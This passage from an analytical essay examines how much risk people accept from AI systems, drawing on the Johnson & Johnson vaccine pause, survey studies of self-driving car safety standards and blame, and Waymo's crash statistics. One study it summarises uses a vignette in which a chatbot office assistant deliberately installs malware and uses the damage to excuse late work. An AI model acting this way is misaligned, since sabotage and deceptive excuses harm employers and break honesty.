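| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

The vaccine was clearly worth the risk for older people, but the balance was closer for women under 50. If a fifth of clotting cases were fatal, as in the first 15, seven cases would mean between one and two deaths, compared with six Covid deaths prevented. A young woman who could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead gave up very little by avoiding this one.

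The models predicted that resuming vaccination at half the earlier rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths and cause 26 clotting cases over six months. Scaling these figures to ten days at the full rate gives very roughly 65 to 160 deaths prevented and three clotting cases caused. The pause would have led to that many more deaths only if everyone who missed a dose had stayed unvaccinated. Most could get another vaccine, and Johnson & Johnson's accounted for under 5% of American doses.

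A larger danger was that the pause would put people off every Covid vaccine. The evidence on this conflicts:

- Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford honors thesis, estimated that 11 million fewer Americans were vaccinated by mid-June as a result, which could have led to 500 more deaths.
- Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated adults. The share who were hesitant was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then leveled off.
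- Rader, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Persistent drop in confidence following US recommended pause of Ad26.COV2.S vaccine administration*, reported a lasting fall in confidence.
- COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no sign that people's intentions had changed and attributed the slowdown to a shortage of remaining enthusiasts.

Kohler's estimate depends on predicting how many people would have come forward without the pause, at a time when most of the eager ones had already been vaccinated. A comparison between countries avoids some of this difficulty. *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, Hilda Bastian's review of 12 studies for PLOS Blogs, describes one that compared nine European countries that suspended the similar AstraZeneca vaccine with 19 that did not. Vaccination fell by less than 1% more in the countries that suspended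 it, which was not a statistically significant difference. I would put more weight on this than on the thesis, though it concerns a different vaccine and different countries. But South Africa, which followed the American pause, had no other vaccine to offer and lost two weeks as a large wave of infections was beginning.

The pause is a weaker example of identified victims outweighing statistical ones than it first appears. Officials stopped a vaccine that could save hundreds of lives because of six patients, who count as identified victims because doctors knew exactly who they were. But the public never learned most of their names. The CDC's account gives their ages, sex and medical conditions but no personal stories or photographs, so the public had little to feel sympathy for.

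The pause also gave investigators time to find out how common the clots were. Nobody knew on April 13, because symptoms began about eight days after vaccination and many recent recipients had not yet had time to fall ill. Within ten days the count rose from six cases to 15, and investigators learned that the risk was concentrated in younger women. Doctors also received urgent advice not to give these patients heparin, a standard treatment for clots. An agency that cared only about the total number of deaths could have paused for these reasons, although it might instead have issued the advice and kept vaccinating people over 50.

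Fear of blame could explain the remaining caution. People more readily blame a regulator for a death caused by a vaccine it authorized than for a Covid death that a faster rollout would have prevented. Fear of blame doesn't require an identified victim. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it, even though nobody could tell which of these the drug had caused.

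## How safe do people want AI to be, and why?

In surveys, people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, but estimates of how much safer range from about one and a half to five times. None of the surveys behind these estimates described a particular victim. People must therefore be strict about machines for reasons that don't depend on knowing who gets hurt. The best-supported reason so far is that they trust machines less than they trust people.

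### Four to five times as safe

Researchers have two main ways of working out which risks people accept. The revealed-preference approach, which dates from 1969, assumes that society has already struck a sensible balance between the risks and benefits of the technology it has. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no more dangerous than an older one with similar benefits, so a self-driving car would only have to match human drivers. The expressed-preference approach asks people what they would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, applied it in South Korea and China as follows:

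1. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. They gave each person, at random, a questionnaire about either human drivers or self-driving cars.
2. Everyone read statistics on road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars and imagined a future in which they provided all daily transport.
3. Each person saw eight death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, and marked each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".
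4. For each rate, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose one of the last two answers. They then fitted a curve showing how acceptance falls as deaths become more frequent.
5. They read the curve backwards. For a given level of acceptance, such as 50%, they found the matching death rate for each kind of driver and divided the human rate by the self-driving rate.

Nobody compared a machine with a person directly, so the result comes from the difference between two groups:

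| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| People asked about human drivers | 272 | 239 |
| People asked about self-driving cars | 277 | 260 |
| Yearly deaths per million that half accepted from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Yearly deaths per million that half accepted from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual yearly road deaths per million | 85 | 188 |
| Average ratio for deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Average ratio for injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |

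Half of the Koreans accepted 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. The average ratios in the table cover acceptance levels from 30% to 80%. Liu and colleagues summarize them as showing that people implicitly want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

The fleet in the billion-mile example causes 2.4 deaths instead of 12, so it is five times as safe as human drivers. That would meet the average safety requirement in China and fall just short of the average in Korea. A fleet three times as safe as human drivers would save eight lives a year but would meet neither requirement.

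The ratios are more believable than the death rates they come from. Half of the Koreans would accept only about an eighth of the risk they already faced from human drivers, and half of the Chinese only about a ninetieth. In earlier surveys, people similarly said that motor vehicles would have to be five to eight times safer to be acceptable. Taken literally, these answers mean that the roads are too dangerous to use, yet people who give them still drive. Someone who is strict about every risk on a questionnaire will be strict about both kinds of driver, and dividing one answer by the other removes much of that strictness.

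If regulators used the death rates themselves, self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe as Korean roads and 376 times as safe as Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues treat figures of this size as an ideal and suggest that four to five times as safe may be the minimum people will tolerate.

They also checked the ratio by telling 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. This group rated its risk about as acceptable as an earlier group had rated the risk of an ordinary taxi (4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale). The match is weaker support than it looks, because a self-driving taxi with only average safety had scored 4.01, so a fivefold improvement raised the rating by just 0.6 points. A taxi two or three times as safe might also have scored too close to the human driver for so small a sample to tell them apart.

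### Would people ride in a slightly safer car?

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies of American attitudes with 4,566 people in total. In the first study, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Researchers at the think tank RAND had argued for allowing the cars on the road once they reached that level of safety.

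The 1,745 people in this study used a slider to set the lowest level of safety they would require, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car from Uber or Lyft. The other half answered about a human driver for the same companies, in a world where the companies measured how safely each driver drove.

Shariff and colleagues offer two explanations for the high demands. One is the better-than-average effect, most people's belief that they are better than average at familiar tasks. The typical respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second study, 896 people ranked themselves against other American drivers, and the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. In both studies, people who thought they drove more safely than a given standard were much less likely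 to accept a car that only met it.

The other explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. When the self-driving car and the human driver were both 75% or both 90% safer than average, fewer people would ride with the car than with the human driver.

But the 11% figure is poor evidence of a double standard. At the lowest levels of safety, slightly more people would ride with the machine than with the human driver, perhaps because a few enthusiasts would try a self-driving car whatever its record. So people are also reluctant to ride with a human who is 10% safer than average, at least when they have to name a minimum in a survey, although they usually get into taxis without knowing the driver's record.

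The third study tested whether the better-than-average effect causes people's high safety demands. In May 2018 Shariff and colleagues recruited 1,925 people online and told half of them that most people overrate themselves, with examples about looks, teaching and driving. Everyone then estimated what share of American drivers they were safer than, and stated the lowest safety ranking they would accept from either a self-driving car or a human driver.

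The lesson lowered people's average ranking of their own driving from 72.5 to 60.6. They also became less demanding of human drivers. But their demands on self-driving cars barely changed, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

This counts against Slotkin's view that people compare the car to an idealized version of themselves. If they did, lowering their opinion of themselves should have lowered the standard for the car. The earlier correlation may have a simpler cause, since some people probably choose high numbers on any slider. The experiment still leaves an 11-point gap between machines and people. Calling it algorithm aversion doesn't explain it, because the aversion itself still needs an explanation.

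These surveys asked people whether they would ride in a self-driving car, but a safety threshold decides whether the cars may operate at all, which also affects people who never ride in one. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI driving, describes a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favorably than drivers did. The paper also criticizes researchers for constantly asking how risky people find the cars but seldom asking how risky they find the human drivers around them. Someone afraid of human drivers might reasonably vote to allow robotaxis that they wouldn't ride in.

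### How much does a death caused by a machine count?

Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, recruited drivers and passers-by near parking facilities in The Hague and Delft and asked them to choose between transport policies as voters. Participants were to imagine the Netherlands in 2045, when about half of all traffic would drive itself. Each person made six choices among three policies, which differed in how much travel time they saved and how many people would die each year because of human-driven cars, technical failures in self-driving cars, and malicious acts such as hacking.

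The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature influenced the choices. For the 197 people who learned that self-driving cars currently killed nobody in the Netherlands, the attractiveness of a policy came out as roughly:

−0.009 × (*H* + 1.54 × *T* + 2.22 × *M*) + 0.032 × *S*

Here *H* is the number of deaths from human-driven cars, *T* the number from technical failures, *M* the number from malicious acts, and *S* the percentage cut in travel time. A death from a technical failure therefore counted 54% more than one from a human-driven car, and one from hacking counted 122% more.

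In the same formula, a 10% cut in travel time adds 0.32 to a policy's score, enough to offset about 36 more deaths a year from human-driven cars or 23 more from technical failures. People therefore do not demand that the technology never kill anyone, since they would accept some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys.

Another group of about 215 people made the same choices after seeing an expert's forecast for 2045, in which self-driving cars already caused well over a hundred deaths a year. The extra weight on technical failures fell from 54% to 12%, too little to distinguish from zero, and the extra weight on malicious acts fell from 122% to 71%. Part of the extra weight thus seems to come from novelty, with deaths standing out more when there were none before.

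Huang and colleagues suggest several reasons for this pattern, including loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The evidence for loss aversion is doubtful. In *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles*, Egner surveyed 447 people about self-driving trucks and found no sign of it. The relationship between acceptance and changes in injuries and traffic jams was strongly curved, which fits the simpler idea that people become less sensitive to each further change.

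The Dutch sample was small and unrepresentative, and 41% of the group who saw a forecast said they had ignored it. Even so, its answers differ greatly from the Korean and Chinese ones. Applied to the billion miles on which human drivers would cause 12 deaths, the studies imply these rough limits for a driverless fleet:

| Study | Extra safety or weight | Most deaths the fleet could cause |
|---|---|---|
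| Liu and colleagues, South Korea | 5.5 times | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, China | 4.7 times | 2.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, no machine-caused deaths so far | 1.54 times | 7.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, machine-caused deaths already common | 1.12 times | 10.7 |

The form of the question may explain part of the difference. People who rate a risk by itself lose nothing by rejecting it, whereas the Dutch respondents had to choose among policies that all involved deaths. Regulators face a similar choice, because people will die in ordinary crashes if autonomous vehicles are kept off the road. This is a reason to prefer the lower Dutch figures as a guide to policy. But an earlier Dutch experiment also asked people to choose, and it found that a death from a software fault counted about four times as much as one caused by a human-driven car, so the form of the question can't be the whole explanation.

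### Who gets the blame after a crash?

Surveys about future risks may miss how people react once somebody has been hurt. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges a case in which glare from a mirrored building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian. Some judges read that the glare had fooled a human driver, and others that it had fooled the sensors of a self-driving taxi. All read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

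In one version, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone, and the judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. They assigned more fault to a self-driving taxi than to a human driver. In another version, the company had already accepted liability, and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. They awarded more for the same injuries when the taxi had driven itself.

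The victim was the same person in both conditions, so knowing who had been hurt can't explain why the judges treated the machine more harshly. The difference must have come from something about the machine or the company behind it.

People sometimes blame a human more than a machine when both are at fault. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed whichever it was. When both did, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies but by only 2.6 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars.

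The machine lost this advantage when it drove alone. It received an average of 49 points of blame when it was the backup to a human driver, 60 when a human was the backup, and 76 when there was no human driver, as in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat.

Other researchers have found that people judge the machine more harshly even when a human shares control. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) reports on one such study of semi-autonomous cars. But Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that the study described the machine's error as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness", which people might judge differently whoever was driving.

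Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by showing 206 people in Britain the same six road incidents with either a human or an autonomous system driving. People blamed the autonomous system more in five incidents. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human much more. A second experiment suggested that this was because a human driver could more easily have seen the danger coming.

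If that is right, people judge each kind of driver by what they think it can do. They expect a computer to react instantly and a person to guess what other people are about to do. The standard for machines could rise as they improve, because people would blame them for more kinds of failure.

*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* describes an experiment in which 396 people put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car and a lot on its manufacturer and the government. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe. Fear of blame, which may have influenced the vaccine pause, could therefore also affect regulators of driverless cars.

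### When one failure counts against every AI

People may generalize more readily from one AI system to others than from one person to others. When a human driver kills someone, for example, few people conclude that humans can't drive. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who deliberately installed malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for late work.

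In the first study, with about 720 participants, the story made people think worse of assistants of the same kind, and the effect was similar for chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and people judged all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. One AI's misbehavior still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but one human's misbehavior did not lower their opinion of humanity.

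People know much more about humans than about AI, so one bad example should change their opinion of AI more than their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest instead that people see AIs as more alike because AIs are outsiders. The study concerned sabotage in an office, which is very different from a fatal accident, and participants rated moral character, not acceptable risk. A closer parallel is a set of 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programs, which Manoli and colleagues describe. In those experiments, an AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of similar systems more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

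People seem to demand less of everyday AI tools. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) found that 24.1% of 170 respondents considered accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools they used at work, but only 8.8% did for tools in their personal life. The question was about importance, so it didn't measure how many errors respondents would accept. Still, the difference suggests that people apply stricter standards to AI when mistakes have more serious consequences.

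Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used real money to measure reactions to AI errors. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

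If participants had assumed that the tool would succeed as often as it just had, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The bids were low from the start, but they fell by only 6 cents while this value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they had reason to doubt that they would match the success rate they had seen. Still, they didn't overreact to additional errors, and they didn't bid significantly less after seeing the tool fail at easy diagrams instead of hard ones.

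The kind of error an AI makes may affect people's trust more than how severe they think the error is. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment on chatbot apologies, people rated factual errors, biased answers and invented answers as about equally severe. But they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a factual error than after a biased or invented answer. Perhaps people think a factual error could be a one-off, but take an invented answer as a sign that the next one could be invented too.

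### Do identified victims explain the demand?

If the emotions usually thought to cause the identifiable victim effect also make people strict about AI, people's feelings about self-driving cars should help explain how much risk they accept. Liu and colleagues tested roughly this with 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea. Each student imagined riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, and read that it was exactly as safe as the average human driver. They then rated their fear and dread, their trust, and how acceptable they found the risk, all on ten-point scales.

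The Chinese students felt much more fear and dread about the self-driving car than about the human driver (6.3 against 4.0). They also trusted it less (5.4 against 6.4) and found its risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups another variable explains. Lower trust accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.73-point gap in accepted risk. The researchers detected no contribution from fear and dread.

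The Korean results were similar, with trust explaining about 0.22 points of a 0.56-point gap. But fear and dread explained most of the 1.5-point gap in the Korean students' willingness to ride. People may refuse to get into a car because it frightens them, yet judge its risk by whether they trust it to drive well.

This is evidence against an emotional explanation of the demand for safety, but it has two weaknesses. First, trusting a driver and accepting the risk of a ride are nearly the same thing, so the two answers would tend to move together even if neither caused the other. Second, the students rated their fear for themselves, while the identifiable victim effect is supposed to depend on sympathy for someone else, and no one in the story was harmed.

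Feelings may matter more after a crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment by Liu, Du and Xu in which people read about an accident involving either a self-driving or a human-driven car. Participants felt worse when the car had driven itself, and these feelings led them to rate the accident as more serious. The experiment also compared drivers, so it doesn't show what difference the victim made.

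People can choose a higher total risk even when there is no identified victim. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 study of betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. Participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and a second vaccine with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They willingly chose the first, although it was twice as likely not to work. People who think of self-driving cars as a safety measure could reject them for the same reason, and a campaign that promises to eliminate crashes might make the reaction worse.

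No published experiment seems to have varied whether people can identify a victim and then measured how much risk they tolerate from AI. The claim that identified victims make people demand safer AI is therefore an inference, mainly from experiments on donations. If someone gives this claim, the second of the argument's four links, a 50% chance of being true instead of 80%, and keeps the first link at 30% and the last two at 80% each, the whole argument has about a 10% chance of being true (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8).

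*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports the closest experiments, which used road-accident dilemmas. The researchers named one self-driving system "Alina" to make it seem more human but left the pedestrians anonymous. Participants judged the human driver's actions more favorably than those of the self-driving vehicles.

Outside AI, *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* reports on discussions among people with a stake in a public health system. Some participants supported general limits on costly treatments but wanted exceptions after hearing about particular fictitious patients. They shifted further after a real patient described being ill and unable to get a treatment that might save him. The identifiable victim effect seems to have influenced their views on policy. But there was no comparison group, the patients came with detailed stories, and a good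 argument may have changed the participants' minds. Like donors, they were also deciding whether to help someone rather than how much danger to allow.

Identified victims might still affect how much safety people demand indirectly, by reducing trust. A fatal crash with a known victim could make people doubt the car's ability to drive, and that doubt could spread to other companies' cars. But a crash report that left out everything about the victim might reduce trust just as much, because people would still learn that the car failed.

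An experiment could separate these possibilities. Participants would all read the same safety record, attributed to either a self-driving fleet or human drivers. Half of each group would also read about a person who died in one of the recorded crashes, and everyone would then state the highest death rate they would allow. If identifying a victim has an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, as the uncorrected average of the donation experiments suggests, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting it. They would need about four times as many to detect a difference of that size between the effect for machines and the effect for human drivers. If the effect were equally strong for both, it would make people stricter about all driving but wouldn't explain why they want machines to be safer than human drivers.

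## How much does one death show about a system's risk?

People who turn against a technology after one death may be learning from it rather than overreacting to a victim. With self-driving cars, how much they should learn depends mainly on how far the fleet had driven. One death in 3 million miles is a reason to worry, but one in 270 million is fewer than average human drivers would have caused over that distance.

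### Expected deaths

Fatal crashes are rare and mostly unconnected, so the number over a given distance roughly follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. Multiply the death rate per mile by the miles driven to get the expected number of deaths, *m*. The chance of exactly *k* deaths is then:

*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

The chance of no deaths is *e*⁻ᵐ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐ.

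The latest full-year rate for American roads is still NHTSA's 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, since the lower rate for early 2026 leaves out the months that usually have more deaths per mile. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have these chances:

| Miles driven | Deaths expected | Chance of no deaths | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.033 | 96.8% | 3.2% |
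| 50 million | 0.55 | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| 270 million | 2.97 | 5.1% | 94.9% |

A death in the first 3 million miles would be a warning, but it would take seven deaths in 270 million miles to be as surprising.

The 3.2% is the chance of a death if the fleet is as safe as human drivers. It is not the chance that the fleet is that safe once somebody has died, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the crash. Suppose the only alternative is that the fleet is ten times as dangerous as human drivers. A fleet that dangerous would have a 23.7% chance of exactly one death in 3 million miles, about 7.4 times as high. Someone who gave this alternative a 5% chance before the crash should now give it about 28%, and someone who gave it 50% should now give it 88%. Both should worry more, but they can still reasonably disagree about whether to stop the fleet.

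A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 30 deaths in 270 million miles, so a total of one practically rules out that level of risk. One death would even be mild evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet five times as safe, like the one in the billion-mile example, has a 33% chance of exactly one death over that distance, compared with 15% for a fleet that only matches human drivers.

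A death early in a program is also weaker evidence about the whole industry than about the company involved. If ten companies each drive 3 million miles as safely as people do, there is a 28% chance that at least one of them kills somebody. The public will hear about that company but very little about the other nine.

### Where the 275 million miles come from

In 2016, two researchers at RAND used similar reasoning to ask how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the human rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and asked for 95% confidence. A fleet at the human rate must then have no more than a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

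- *e*⁻ᵐ = 0.05, so *m* = −ln(0.05) = 2.996 expected deaths
- miles needed = 2.996 / 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million

Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial that either ends in a death or doesn't, which gives the same answer when deaths are this rare. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Meeting other standards takes far more driving. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet were as dangerous as human drivers. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

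A fleet five times as safe as human drivers has only about a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a test that allows no deaths over that distance would often fail it. A fairer test would allow a few deaths over a longer distance. With a limit of two deaths in about 570 million miles, the same fleet would pass 87% of the time, while a fleet no safer than human drivers would still pass only 5% of the time.

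The required death-free distance also depends on the death rate used for comparison. It would be 217 million miles at the 2021 American rate of 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, and 294 million at the early 2026 rate of 1.02.

A safety researcher objects in a mailing list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the miles should be judged by how much they add to those reasons. This approach is more realistic, but the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence in a car after safe driving depends heavily on how confident people were in it before.

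### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It collected most of them in about eighteen months, in a working taxi service and not in tests before release. The counts below follow from its published comparison with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
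|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |

Waymo had three of the most serious crashes, against a baseline of 58. Allowing for chance in that small count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

Peer reviewers have checked the method behind Waymo's safety figures, but not each update of the figures. A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. But Waymo did this research itself.

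The best outside check on Waymo's crash record is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, but human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. To make the two sets of reports comparable, the researchers read the description of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

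Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes passed or may have passed this test, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own result. Waymo supplied the mileage, so the study isn't wholly independent, but the company did not choose which crashes counted.

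No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for this comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that, as a result, nobody can know how often their cars crash per mile. After a death in one of those fleets, outsiders could not even work out how many deaths to expect.

### How fair is the comparison?

The human baseline depends heavily on which roads and crashes it includes. Waymo uses police records for ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding places.

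The human injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since dense streets are more dangerous, but the fivefold gap shows how much the human rate depends on them. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city, which is 47% fewer than even the lower human rate, a deliberately harsh comparison.

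TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that both baselines include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive. If those people crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes compared with them would be about 90% instead of 95%, but the 68% reduction in the IIHS study would fall to about 37%.

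Results also vary by place. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes. Neither comparison covers freeways or snow.

Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused no injuries, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction.

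Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks constant software changes make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyze. Most of the miles are recent, so the total mainly reflects recent versions, but an update installed last week has almost no record of its own. A good safety record is evidence that the company tests its updates well, but it can't rule out a serious mistake in the newest one.

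### Fatal crashes and who caused them

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a reliable one. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo in 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average and a 33% chance of none, so its record is only weak evidence that it has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

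This rate is twice the national death rate used earlier, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death, but this rate counts two vehicles. A robotaxi company has to report the crash whichever car is its own, so the vehicle count is the fairer benchmark for a single fleet. Using it raises the chance of a death in the first 3 million miles from 3.2% to 6.4%, which makes an early death somewhat less alarming. If this rate still applies, we would expect about six fatal crashes from a fleet with Waymo's present mileage.

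A car can also be in a fatal crash without causing it. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. The car was standing still in 28 of the 64. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that reduction could be due to chance.

A car that drives into a pedestrian, as an Uber test car did in 2018, therefore gives much stronger evidence about its driving than a car hit from behind at a red light. But it would be a mistake to leave out every crash that was legally someone else's fault, because a robotaxi that often brakes for no reason will cause collisions in which the driver behind gets the blame. Both comparisons capture that harm by counting crashes regardless of fault, but they miss crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi. If a stopped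 Waymo makes two other cars swerve into each other, the crash does not appear in the company's results.

### A defect that every car shares

The Poisson formula assumes that deaths occur independently. This is nearly true for human drivers, because one person's failure to notice a red light reveals almost nothing about the driver in the next lane. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so if a software error makes one car fail, the others will probably fail in the same situation.

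Suppose an investigation into one death in the billion-mile fleet finds such a mistake. The situation that triggers it comes up once every 50 million miles, or 20 times a year, and one failure in ten is fatal. The defect then causes 2 of the fleet's 2.4 deaths a year, and repairing it would leave 0.4. The fleet was already five times as safe as human drivers, so nobody looking only at its death rate would have seen a problem or known what to repair.

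A shared defect can also cause several deaths in quick succession. If an update makes every car misread a common type of junction, the next week could be far worse than one would expect from the fleet's record. This risk can justify stopping even a fleet with an excellent record for long enough to find out what went wrong, though a long stop also leads to deaths that the fleet would have prevented.

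On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to Sataua. Similar incidents in May had already led the company to suspend freeway rides and change its system. TechSpot links to a report that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis over the problem. A bad sign could partly explain why all three cars made the same mistake, as it could for three human drivers. But since the cars repeated the error months after Waymo changed the system, the most likely explanation is that the change didn't fix the problem.

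Waymo's crash statistics leave out freeways, so they would not include any of the recent incidents. The company says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of victims would not include them either.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data over millions of miles and not by an "isolated incident". That is good advice for deciding whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall, but following it could mean missing a defect, because an isolated incident may be the first sign of one.

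Investigators can often tell a defect from bad luck by recreating the crash in a simulator and slightly changing details such as the speed of a pedestrian or the angle of the sun. If the software fails in most versions, the problem is likely to recur on the road, but if it fails in only a few, the crash was probably closer to a freak event.

A victim's name and face add no evidence about a system's risk. People who are learning about the system should therefore take a near miss as seriously as a death with the same cause, and relax once tests show that the fault is fixed. If they are reacting to the victim, they will tend to ignore the near miss and stay alarmed after the repair. California's decision in November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways looks more like learning, since it followed incidents in which nobody was hurt.

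## What followed when AI systems harmed known people?

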